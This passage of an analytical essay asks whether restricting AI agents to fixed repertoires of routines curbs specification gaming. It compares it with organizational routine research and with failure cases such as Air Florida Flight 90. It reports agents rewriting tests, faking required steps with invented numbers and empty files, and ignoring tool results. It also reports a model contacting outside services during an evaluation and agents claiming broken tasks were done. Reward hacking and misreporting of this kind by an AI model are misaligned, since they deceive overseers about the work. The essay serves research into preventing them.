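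The restricted models hardly ever rewrote the tests once they could, even though Langlois and Everitt found that agents trained under a restriction can learn to work around it. But the models' restriction was harder to exploit than the one in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, because no choice they made during training could bring the missing action back. The models were also small and had trained for 200 steps. METR's tests of o3 suggest that a more capable model may not need practice, because it can read the scoring program and work out an exploit during the task.

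Both sets of models could write any code, so the experiment varied only one action in an otherwise open-ended agent. It is still unusually clean evidence that the actions available to an agent while it learns affect how it behaves later.

### Removing the means compared with forbidding them

Wu and Tang also tried to discourage hacking in the models that kept access. Their best method measures how strongly a model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, and reduces the reward when the resemblance is high. This cut hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. A penalty from a second language model, used as a judge, reduced it to 31.6% and 23.6%. All of these rates are far above the 2.5% and 1.9% that came from never offering the action, and the models also solved fewer problems. Wu and Tang, who granted access in order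 to study hacking, note that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method.

Telling agents not to cheat is the easiest way to discourage it, but the effect is inconsistent. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Under ordinary instructions, 33.0% of attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The agents still had the means to cheat, so forbidding one exploit partly redirected them to another, and the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the software that ran the test.

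Other researchers found both larger and smaller effects. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents worked on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts about the validity of results lowered that by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the short programming problems in *ImpossibleBench*, though o3 still cheated on 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, it cut GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

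Telling an agent in its prompt to "use only these four procedures" therefore gives it a fixed repertoire in name only, and these results suggest that agents would follow such an instruction unevenly.

### Steps that agents skip or fake

The most common exploit in Thaman's experiments, at 31% of the total, was skipping or faking steps that the task required. In one task, agents had to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, read the program that checked submissions and found that it checked for three numbers in a report and a file with the right name, but never opened that file. The model then made up three plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

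The five steps described a routine, but the agent could produce a step's output without performing the step. If software had run the training step and passed the resulting model straight to the evaluation step, the agent could not have handed in an empty file. Thaman's step checks offer partial protection by requiring evidence that a step happened, such as a result that the grader can recompute or a marker that only the real command produces. On their own, these checks reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.4%.

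Enforcing the steps still doesn't guarantee that an agent uses what they produce. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool, as their procedure requires, and then guess the answer from what they already know. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of research agents, calls this tool-call hacking. The search routine runs to completion. The gaming happens in the next routine, when the model writes an answer that ignores the search results, so a record of which routines ran would not show it.

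Specification gaming is worst where an agent can't check its own work. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the output of the previous one. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on data the agent can't see. Thaman attributes the jump to this hidden data rather than to length itself, because it occurred at the same point in all four families of tasks. If that is right, long routines aren't dangerous in themselves, and designers should worry most about steps whose success the agent can't confirm.

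### A way to stop

Zhong and colleagues got one of their largest reductions in cheating by adding an option for agents to submit a set phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run at once. Their instructions for the SWE-bench tasks already told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed. But the surrounding software required a fixed number of turns and returned details of the failure after each failed submission, so an agent that followed the instruction had no way to end the run. With the new option, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly.

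The option to ask for help is a simple escalation routine, and it cut GPT-5's cheating by five-sixths while leaving every existing exploit available. Asking for help gives up any chance of passing, so something besides the score must have influenced GPT-5 and o3, perhaps their instructions. Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated about half the time without the option, changed much less. Because the effect varies so much between models, a designer has to test the routine on the model that will use it.

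The experiment also makes the option look somewhat better than it would in real work, because flagging was the right response to every altered task. Most real tasks are possible, and an agent might ask for help whenever a task is merely hard. The small loss on the original tasks suggests that these models mostly didn't do this, at least on SWE-bench.

Averaged over all the models, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised their pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. An agent that has failed honestly several times has more reason to try cheating. Limiting retries is therefore another restriction worth considering, and on these figures it would lower the pass rate on ordinary tasks by only three percentage points.

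Impossible tasks also arise by accident. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the July cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a run in which a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. No harm resulted. AISI counts it as cheating when a model leaves the scope of its task or breaks the rules. A fixed repertoire without network access would have prevented the contact, and a way to report a broken task might have made it unnecessary.

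### Harder tasks and newer models

Each of Thaman's tasks has a harder version, with up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, or more misleading files. The available exploits are the same in both versions. The typical honest solution grew from 12 commands to 23, and the share of runs with an exploit rose for all 13 models. The average share doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8%, though so few cases could be due to chance.

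Wu and Tang's results fit this pattern, since their models returned to cheating when honest solutions earned too little. Together, the two studies suggest that restricting agents carelessly is risky. A repertoire that leaves out useful tools makes honest work harder, as Thaman's harder versions did. If it also leaves an exploit in place, the agent may use that exploit more than it would have with all its tools. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* made the work harder too, but avoided this problem because it also removed the means of cheating.

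Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones cheat much less. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and repeats each variant of its scenarios five times. Gray Swan lists reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The order at the top is uncertain because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

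These figures depend on how many exploits a test leaves open and how hard it is to complete the task honestly, so none is a fixed property of a model. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the share of runs that included an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute regards its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases.

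On tasks like Gray Swan's, even a perfect repertoire could prevent cheating in fewer than one run in a hundred with GPT-6.2 Astra, but in about one in two with Grok 4.7. For ordinary work, switching to a model that cheats less may well reduce gaming more than confining one that cheats often, while sacrificing less flexibility. The case for confinement is stronger on hard tasks, where even careful models begin to cheat, and for the cheaper or downloadable models that many people will use anyway.

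## How organizational routines store competence and keep behaviour stable

Organizational researchers study routines mainly as a store of knowledge. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argue that routines are a firm's most important store of knowledge about how to do its work. If so, a fixed repertoire may both remove options from an agent and give it knowledge about the job that its score leaves out. But Nelson and Winter also describe workplaces where people shirk and break rules every day without disturbing the routine, so organizations provide evidence both for and against the idea that fixed repertoires limit gaming.

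### Skills and tacit knowledge

Nelson and Winter begin with individual skills, which they treat as the counterpart of organizational routines. Their examples include serving a tennis ball, driving a car and judging which job candidate to hire. Like a computer program, a skill takes little effort to start, and finishing each step triggers the next. A good typist can type "through" without thinking but has to slow down and concentrate to type "hguorht".

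Skilled people make many choices but rarely deliberate over them. An experienced driver keeps the car on the road with small turns of the wheel while planning the day or talking to a passenger. On a Saturday morning, the same driver may take the ramp towards work after setting out for the hardware store. According to Nelson and Winter, someone who follows a practised sequence acts smoothly but may carry out the wrong one, while someone who considers every step is more alert but slower and clumsier. This trade-off favours routines more than usual when the danger is specification gaming, because a person who isn't comparing options at every step may make mistakes like the driver's but isn't looking for loopholes.

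Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the example of swimmers. They stay afloat partly by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, though most don't know they do it.

Nelson and Winter give several reasons why such knowledge stays tacit. A tennis serve is too fast for anyone to give instructions during it. Performers may also depend on conditions they have never noticed, such as the lighting, and so can't list them. A description that covers every detail also tends to obscure how the details fit together.

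They add that the cost of putting knowledge into words matters more than whether it could be done in principle. In emergencies, people on the ground have used a radio to talk someone without a pilot's skills through landing a small plane. Knowledge is often tacit only because nobody has had enough reason to spell it out. A company that wants software to run a routine a million times has a much stronger reason to spell it out than a company with three clerks.

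### How organizations remember

In Nelson and Winter's account, each member of an organization has a repertoire, and most of it goes unused at work. A lathe operator may be able to make many different parts, drive a truck and cook bacon and eggs, but the factory needs the operator to make only a few specific parts.

Messages determine which routine each person performs. A message can be an order from a supervisor, a hand signal, an invoice in the post or the clock reaching a certain hour. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-built car makes the next operation possible and shows that it is due. The worker interprets the message and performs the matching routine, which usually creates a message for somebody else. Nobody needs to understand the whole process, or even anybody else's job.

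On this account, people in a well-run office have a very broad range of options, and their behaviour is orderly because they respond to the same message in the same way. The equivalent in an AI agent is the rule that selects actions rather than the repertoire it selects from. Organizations are therefore better evidence for fixing the links between situations and routines than for limiting the number of routines.

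Nelson and Winter say that organizations "remember by doing". Written records help, but they can't capture the tacit part of each job or all the associations between messages and actions, so an organization retains a routine mainly by performing it. People lose skill at procedures they seldom use. A lapse by one person can then put colleagues in a situation that their own routines don't cover. Drills can preserve a rarely used procedure, but they cost money and never quite match real conditions.

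Escalation routines are prone to this problem because, ideally, people rarely need them. An office's procedure for reporting a serious fault may fail because nobody has used it for two years. Software doesn't deteriorate from disuse in the same way, but the systems around it change, so an AI agent's routine for contacting a person may still send messages to an address that no longer exists. Engineers therefore have their own reason to run drills.

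Nelson and Winter quote a story from Polanyi that illustrates how much a written plan can miss. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new imported machine for blowing electric light bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb. Presumably the German factory had some knowledge or condition that did not come with the machine. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't identify what was missing, but it is a good reason not to assume that a routine will work wherever someone installs it.

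A firm that opens a second plant can copy its routines by having each new worker learn from the person who does the same job at the old plant, so nobody has to describe the whole system. Nelson and Winter still expect the copy to differ from the original, because some skills take years to acquire, some workers are poor teachers, and others don't want to reveal how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take.

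### A card game

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game to study how routines form and whether each person stores their part of a shared routine as procedural memory. Procedural memory is memory for how to do things. It is fairly automatic and hard to put into words, unlike memory for facts and events.

The game uses six cards: the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card that the other can't see. Two more cards lie face down on the table, one lies face up, and one lies face up in a position called the target. The pair has to get the 2 of hearts onto the target. On each turn, a player either swaps their card with one on the table or passes. One player may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other only if they have the same number. The two earn money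 as a team, and earn more for finishing quickly and in few moves.

Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, each playing the same 40 hands. In one hand, the colour player held the 2 of hearts but couldn't put it on the target, because the 3 of clubs was there and the colour player couldn't put a red card on a black one. In several pairs, the number player picked up the 3 of hearts and swapped it for the 3 of clubs, and the colour player then swapped in the 2 of hearts. This took five moves, counting passes.

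Other pairs solved the same hand in six moves by a different route. The colour player swapped the 2 of hearts for the 2 of clubs, leaving the 2 of hearts face up on the table, and put the 2 of clubs on the target. The number player could then pick up the 2 of hearts and swap it for the 2 of clubs on the target. One pair made 20 moves on this hand.

Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs that a pair had developed a routine: more reliable play, faster play, repeated sequences of moves, and occasional use of a sequence that wasn't the best one available. According to Wollersheim and Heimeriks in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, the original experiment then disrupted play by having the players exchange roles and making the 2 of clubs the card they had to put on the target. In Wollersheim and Heimeriks's extended version, 84 pairs played more than 6,700 hands before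 and after such a change. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded from their players' behaviour that individuals store their parts of a routine in procedural memory.

Egidi argues that players can't memorize a sequence for each deal, because there are several hundred, so they learn a few personal if-then rules instead. For example, if the 3 of hearts is on the target, the colour player looks for the 2 of hearts, and the number player puts it face up if he or she has it. When both players follow such rules, they produce a coordinated sequence that neither planned. A number player who tries to help with the search usually makes the pair less efficient than one who just reveals the card. Egidi also notes that the experiment can't establish whether the rules are tacit, because it doesn't test whether players are aware of them.

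The players in this game had no way to cheat, and their pay closely matched the goal, so the results are not direct evidence about specification gaming. They do show that people can settle into a routine within a single session and then miss better sequences of moves. A pair that overlooks a shorter honest solution would probably also overlook a dishonest one.

### Requirements that no score mentions

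Nelson and Winter's account suggests an argument for restricting agents that doesn't depend on the number of options. Suppose a fraudster once sent a company a fake letter with new bank details for a supplier. Since then, the company's clerks have always telephoned a supplier, using the number already on file, before changing its bank details. The company now scores an agent on how many invoices it processes per hour. If the agent searches for a high score, it will soon stop making the calls, because they take time and almost every letter is genuine. If it instead runs the clerks' routine, it will keep making them, even if nobody remembers the fraud and the score doesn't count the calls.

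Like the cleaning robot's nested plans, the routine contains information that the proxy lacks, in this case a requirement that the designer never had to think of.

Nelson and Winter also give a reason to distrust changes that look like improvements. In a complex organization, a change that seems obviously better from one position can do harm elsewhere, and nobody understands the whole organization well enough to rule that out. They compare such undirected changes to biological mutations, which are harmful on average. They also warn that the best policy according to a firm's mathematical model may do worse in the real market than the policy it replaces. An AI agent that searches for a high score makes many changes that look like improvements, and it judges them all by that single score.

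The strength of this argument depends on what has tested the routine. A firm's routines have survived in a market, and survival mainly requires profit, which is another proxy. A routine that makes it tedious for customers to cancel a subscription may survive for decades. Routines also reflect only the situations the firm has met, so they may fail in new ones. Old procedures are therefore not always sound, but the invoice example needs only the weaker claim that they often contain some requirements that a new score omits, which is hard to dispute.

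### The manual and the working routine

The knowledge in a routine may be lost when the routine is turned into software. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter, 2005) argues that a routine consists of what people actually do, rather than what managers want them to do. A designer who copies the company's manual into an agent's repertoire may therefore give the agent procedures that nobody in the company has ever followed.

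In 2003, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland developed this distinction between the general idea people have of a routine, such as "how we hire", and what particular people do on a particular occasion. Becker and colleagues draw on their work to argue that the people who carry out a routine can almost always amend it. Similarly, Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) observe that some researchers who make the common comparison between routines and computer programs have also noted that routines adapt.

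The same written procedure can support different routines. Becker and colleagues cite research on ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. French firms that adopted it reproduced their existing structures of authority, whereas in Germany it reinforced the autonomy of skilled workers. Writing a routine down can also change it. When a small food company documented its practices for the standard, the process altered traditional ways of working and provoked resistance.

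A designer could instead train an agent on records of what people do. This would capture useful habits that the manual leaves out, but also bad ones. For example, the manual may require two clerks to check every large payment, while in practice the second clerk signs without looking. The clerks may also telephone suppliers, which the manual doesn't mention. An agent trained on records would learn both habits, while an agent built from the manual would make the second check but not the call. To get both right, somebody has to watch the clerks, ask about each departure from the manual, and decide whether it is good sense or laziness. This is slow, and it is probably the largest overlooked part of the work of building a good repertoire.

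Tacit knowledge is also hard to inspect. If nobody can say what a routine depends on, nobody can check that those conditions still hold. In a 1982 footnote, Nelson and Winter suggest that a complex machine can embody something like tacit knowledge, since it works but nobody can explain how. This is also a fair description of a language model. If a model learns a routine from examples, the engineer may get the clerks' competence without being able to read the steps, and so lose one of the main advantages of a fixed repertoire.

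Even an accurate manual helps only if the agent follows it, and skipping or faking required steps was the most common exploit in Thaman's tests. It is safest to have software, rather than the agent, carry out each step, but then someone must describe the step precisely enough to program it, and people can't describe tacit knowledge. A designer can therefore enforce the explicit parts of a routine much more firmly than the tacit parts, which may be more valuable.

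### Routines as a truce

Members of an organization have different interests, and they may know their jobs without wanting to do them. Nelson and Winter argue that people still do their part because a working routine is also a truce. Workers do the usual amount of work, supervisors hand out the usual number of reprimands, executives avoid open fights over power, and nobody demands major changes.

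The terms of the truce can be different from the official rules. A firm's official hours may be nine to five, while little work gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Some shop clerks might ignore customers if the manager never checked, so the manager checks occasionally, which keeps the problem within limits. Some workers shirk whenever they can, so how much work they do depends on how closely someone supervises them, and it stays the same as long as the supervision does.

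On this view, a routine is stable when people rarely surprise one another, whether or not they obey the rules. Their interests still conflict, but in predictable ways. Such a truce can keep the relationship between a measure and its goal steady even when people misreport the measure. For example, if every time sheet overstates the hours by about 10%, a manager can allow for it, and the time sheets remain useful.

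However, the truce weakens the case for trusting old routines. Nelson and Winter describe how people avoid even sensible changes because colleagues might take them as an attack on their position. A procedure may require a third signature because it once prevented a serious error or because a department head insisted on being consulted, and the two cases look the same from outside. Some of the stability that seems to come from accumulated knowledge comes instead from old bargains, which an agent that runs the routine will also preserve.

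Nelson and Winter also see limits to what formal controls achieve. They say that without financial controls, more bank employees would probably take money from the till or approve doubtful loans to businesses in which they have a stake. The controls are part of everybody's job and stop the worst behaviour, but they leave people a good deal of freedom except in simple, closely watched work. How people use that freedom depends on other things, such as pay for measured output, whether they like the work, what they hope to gain from a long career at the firm, and the attitudes they bring with them.

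This supports the earlier suspicion that people give procedures too much credit for good behaviour in offices. Bank clerks are also kept honest by their careers and consciences. If a designer gives an AI agent the bank's procedures but nothing equivalent to these, the procedures would have to prevent far more misconduct on their own than they do in the bank.

### Gaming within the routine

Nelson and Winter write that routine operation is compatible with "laxity, slippage, rule-breaking, defiance, and even sabotage", as long as these occur regularly enough for colleagues to expect them. The organization adjusts to them so thoroughly that some members suddenly going back to the official rules would disrupt everybody else's work.

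Workers sometimes game specifications deliberately. In a work-to-rule, they follow every written rule exactly and do nothing beyond it, which slows the work badly. Management can't easily discipline them because they haven't broken any rules.

A work-to-rule shows that a written procedure is a specification, and usually an incomplete one. An agent given a procedure instead of a score can therefore still satisfy the specification without doing the job. The risk depends on the step. If a step is ordinary code that copies a number from one form to another, following it exactly does the job. But if the step is "review the application" or "give a reason for the refund", a language model can approve every application after a sentence of empty comment, or write "customer request" every time. The designer gains most by making vague steps precise, and has to watch most closely the steps that remain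 vague.

Rules can also lower effort by showing people how little they can get away with. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, whose work influenced Nelson and Winter, observed this in industrial workplaces in the 1950s. If a rule requires staff to answer every customer within 24 hours, someone who used to answer within the hour learns that there is no hurry. When managers respond by supervising more closely, staff become more resentful and have even less reason to do more than the minimum.

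The first part of this can apply to an AI agent that feels no resentment. If the agent earns full marks for passing a check, it gains nothing by doing better than the check requires. For example, if the data-entry agent's routine requires a summary of at least 100 words, and nothing assesses the summary's quality, training will not favour a good summary over 100 words of filler. A minimum standard inside a routine is another proxy, which the agent can aim to meet and not exceed.

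People outside an organization can exploit its routines too. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid the report. The law treats this as an offence in itself, which suggests that the response was predictable. Informal routines can also be exploited. Nelson and Winter mention workers who decide what to do first partly by how panicked or furious a message sounds, so anyone who discovers this can get faster service by sounding furious.

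Software may be easier to exploit in this way than people are. A clerk who gets the same odd request ten times in a morning will probably become suspicious, but a fixed routine responds the tenth time as it did the first, unless someone has programmed it to count repeated requests. An attacker can therefore keep trying different inputs until one works. But a routine also limits what the attacker can gain. Finding the phrase that triggers a refund gets the attacker a refund, which may be much less than they could get by manipulating an open-ended agent with access to the company's accounts.

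### What counts as a routine

Research on routines is hard to apply because researchers don't agree on what a routine is. Nelson and Winter use the word for a whole organization's repeated activity, for one person's skill, and for habits of problem-solving, such as appointing a committee. They even count a firm's use of formal optimization methods as a routine.

By the mid-1990s, researchers were using the word "routine" in such varied senses that it was causing trouble. In *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations*, Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues (1996) report on a workshop held because of this problem, which Winter attended. Some participants wanted to reserve the word for automatic behaviour. Others, whom the report calls "imperialists", included deliberate choices and tended to regard any procedure that someone can execute as a routine.

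The dispute was still going on in 2014, when Cohen, Levinthal and Warglien proposed a new term in *Collective performance*, partly to avoid it. The management scholar Nicolai Foss, like other critics, finds the concept of routines poorly defined, and he and Teppo Felin have called for researchers to explain routines in terms of the individuals who carry them out. Cohen, Levinthal and Warglien agree that the field needs more precision, but they argue that such an explanation has to start from habit, because a theory in which individuals weigh the consequences of each option would leave out what makes routines distinctive.

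The research's implications for AI agents depend on how "routine" is defined. If optimization counts as a routine, restricting agents to routines rules out nothing, because even an agent whose only routine is "find the action with the highest score" would qualify. The evidence about automatic behaviour, such as the card game, applies to routines in the narrower sense of fixed patterns of steps. Evidence that firms do well with routines for research or strategy does not apply to them, because those routines organize a search instead of replacing it.

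### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Even on the narrow definition, people and AI agents follow routines for different reasons. People stop deliberating because attention is scarce. A clerk busy with the next form has little time to think about loopholes. A language model following a procedure may have plenty of computing power left over, and developers often train such models to reason at length before each step. A familiar task often stops people from searching for alternatives, but a designer can't assume it will stop a model. The designer has to take the choice away from the model by having other software select the routine and carry it out.

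People also repair routines as they carry them out. Cohen, Levinthal and Warglien assume that habits are generally not mindless, and reserve the term "dead routine" for the extreme case in which people repeat an action without due regard to its context. A clerk who finds that a form has no box for a customer's problem may write a note in the margin. Ordinary code cannot improvise such a note because it does only what somebody programmed it to do. A language model could, but the same freedom would allow it to write something else. A routine that has worked for years in an office may have depended on thousands of such repairs, and an agent confined to the official steps would run it without them.

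The idea of a truce doesn't apply well to AI agents either, because it requires parties who know what they stand to lose. Employees hold back partly because they could lose a promotion or a job in an open conflict. An AI agent may have been trained towards a score that conflicts with its designer's aims, but it usually has no career to protect and no standing bargain with a supervisor. A routine made of ordinary code needs no truce, but if a language model carries out the steps, the designer needs some other reason to expect that it will follow them as intended.

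Software differs most clearly from an organization in how exactly it can be copied. Nelson and Winter expect a routine to change when a firm moves it to a new plant, because new people have to learn it. An engineer can make identical copies of an agent's code and model, so a million agents can share a routine that took years to get right. An exact copy may still fail in new surroundings, as the bulb machine did in Hungary. Copying also reproduces faults, so a loophole in an agent's routine is present in every copy from the day the company installs it, whereas a clerk's shortcut may never spread beyond one office.

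## How fixed routines fail when the situation is new

A fixed routine can fail to serve its purpose even if the agent isn't pursuing a score. Suppose the data-entry agent opens a file that contains only the words "page not found". The file isn't empty, so the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one and summarizes the words as if they were an article. Or the file may hold a real article, which the agent summarizes well, but the office has moved to a new database and nobody reads the old one. The agent runs the right routine, but the routine assumes that the old database is still in use. Or the file may hold a video, which no routine covers. Without a way to report the problem, the agent might record the video's title as the closest it can get to a summary.

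These failures need different remedies. Better recognition of situations wouldn't help with the database, and checking the database wouldn't help with the video.

### Mistaking a new situation for a familiar one

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 was waiting to leave Washington National Airport in a snowstorm. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) puts the delay at about an hour and 45 minutes. Once the engines were running, the first officer read out a checklist and the captain answered each item. For "anti-ice", the system that keeps ice out of the engines, the captain answered "off". Soon after takeoff, the plane hit a bridge. According to Galison's *An Accident of History*, some people who listened to the cockpit tape heard "on", but FBI analysts judged the word to be "off".

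*Habitual routines in task-performing groups* (Gersick and Hackman, 1990) uses this exchange to illustrate how a group can repeat a familiar pattern without choosing it over the alternatives. Neither pilot had much experience of snow or cold, as The Weather Network's *The cascade of negligence* notes, so "off" was probably the right answer on most of their flights. The NTSB blamed the crew for not using engine anti-ice and for taking off with snow and ice on the wings, and the captain for not abandoning the takeoff when the engine instruments gave odd readings. These findings are consistent with habit playing a role but don't establish it, and both pilots died, so it remains an inference.

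The case doesn't count against written procedures, because the flight manual required engine anti-ice in those conditions, as Code7700, a training site for pilots, reports from the accident investigation. Software that followed the manual and could detect the conditions would have switched the system on. The fault was in the crew's own routine, which linked the checklist item to an answer without taking account of the weather. An AI agent's selection rule can have the same fault if its condition leaves out the feature that has changed. For example, the rule "if the file isn't empty, summarize it" doesn't check whether the file contains an error message.

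Psychologists have produced this kind of mistake in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. A series of problems could all be solved by filling B, then pouring off A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). With jars of 21, 133 and 6 units, for example, this gives 100. Later problems also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, the long method gives 20, but so does A − C. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese paper on 15 years of tests with such problems, reports that 83% of people used the long method after the earlier practice, compared with 0.6% without it.

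On those problems, the habit wastes only a little effort. But Luchins also included a problem that the long method can't solve. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The long method gives 42, while A − C gives 25. An anonymous online version of the experiment, *The Einstellung Effect*, gives failure rates of 64% for people with practice and 5% for people without. Warnings helped somewhat. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution to one problem, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Experts show the effect too. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that chess experts who knew a familiar solution kept attending to it while reporting that they were looking for a better one.

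*Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior* (Bonini and Egidi) describes an experiment by Egidi and Narduzzo (1997) that used the card game in which two players try to get the 2 of hearts onto a target. The game has two main strategies. Either the number player puts a red card on the target and the colour player finishes, or the colour player puts the 2 of clubs there and the number player finishes. Thirty pairs practised on 15 hands that favoured one strategy, and another 30 practised on 15 hands that favoured the other. All 60 pairs then played the same 27 hands, on which the two strategies were equally good overall. Each group kept favouring the strategy it had practised, and ten pairs stuck to a single strategy throughout.

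In a follow-up, Bonini and Egidi added hands designed as traps. In one, a red card already lay on the target, so the colour player only had to get the 2 of hearts and swap it in. Of the 23 pairs who had learned to start with the 2 of clubs, nine got stuck because the colour player picked up the 2 of clubs, which couldn't go on a red card, while the number player held on to the 2 of hearts. Ten of 21 pairs got stuck on a trap for the other strategy.

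People form the habit even when they play without a partner. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) had 480 visitors to an Italian music festival play both roles themselves, first on 16 hands that favoured one strategy and then on up to 16 mixed hands. Among those who reached the mixed hands, 19% of people trained on one strategy and 35% of people trained on the other used their trained strategy at least three-quarters of the time, although it was best in only about half the hands.

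Most players in these experiments adapted, and more than half the pairs avoided each trap. A fixed link in software can't adapt this way. If its condition omits the relevant feature, it will select the wrong routine every time that feature matters.

### An assumption that no longer holds

The crew of Flight 90 also relied on an instrument that no longer worked. To set takeoff power, pilots advance the throttles until a gauge of engine pressure shows the right figure, which for this flight was 2.04. *Safety Pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that with ice blocking its probe, the gauge would show 2.04 when the true figure was about 1.70. The engine sound on the cockpit tape matched 1.70. Setting power by the gauge was the right routine for a takeoff, but it works only when the probe is clear.

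AI agents' reusable skills have the same weakness. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, uses the term "skill drift" for when a skill that was correct when written silently becomes wrong as the environment changes. For example, after a company lowers the amount above which expenses need approval, its agent might keep applying the old limit.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such changes. Six language models completed a task with a small online service, such as scheduling a meeting in a calendar. The researchers then changed one detail of the service without announcing it and set a similar task. In one case, they renamed the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". One agent used "attendees" again, even though the tool's current definition listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown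 field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

Other changes altered what a number meant, so that priority 4 became the highest instead of priority 1. When the documentation gave only the range of these numbers, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded. Agents with outdated experience did worse than those with none, succeeding only 23% of the time. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded on only 26% to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent reported the task as done.

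None of these agents had to follow a fixed routine. They could have searched the documentation, but those with experience did so before acting in at most 6% of runs. A fixed script would probably have done even worse, because some agents noticed and corrected their mistakes.

Warnings helped these agents less than they helped Luchins's subjects. Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when it was in the agent's general instructions, but raised it to 99% when it came with the request itself. Checking the documentation helped only if it contained the answer. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes was more dependable, raising success to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. However, this took more than twice as many model calls as a task done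 with up-to-date experience.

Programming agents also follow outdated instructions, but mainly when they have no other information to rely on. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. In 84 runs with an outdated file location, they never went to it, because they found the right file within two calls. In the 133 runs where agents followed an outdated instruction, they mentioned the instruction file beforehand only twice, so a supervisor reading along would have had little warning.

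Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested a system in which software gives an agent one step of a company procedure at a time and releases the next only after the agent reports the current one complete. One procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, relied on a faulty barcode checker that decided whether a barcode matched by whether the order number was odd or even. Following this procedure faithfully gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents that received the whole procedure at once were right more often because they worked around the faulty tool. Schabert and Peters left this procedure out of their main results because the fault lay in the benchmark. That is reasonable, but the case also illustrates what can happen when a company's systems change and its procedures do not. In most of the experiments on gaming, skipping a required check would count as cheating, but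 here it produced better answers.

Even an agent that is free to depart from a procedure may fail to cope with change. *SWE-Shift* (2026) altered conditions while programming agents were working. All 17 systems scored zero when a tool, permission or session changed partway through a task, and also when they had to replace outdated evidence. When a hidden constraint came to light during the task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%. If open-ended agents handle such changes this badly, confining an agent may sacrifice less adaptability than it seems to.

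### When nothing in the repertoire fits

An agent that must choose from a list can choose with apparent confidence even when every option is wrong. Suppose a classifier scores how well three routines fit a customer's message, and the scores are −8, −12 and −13, all very poor. Classifiers commonly turn scores $s_i$ into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

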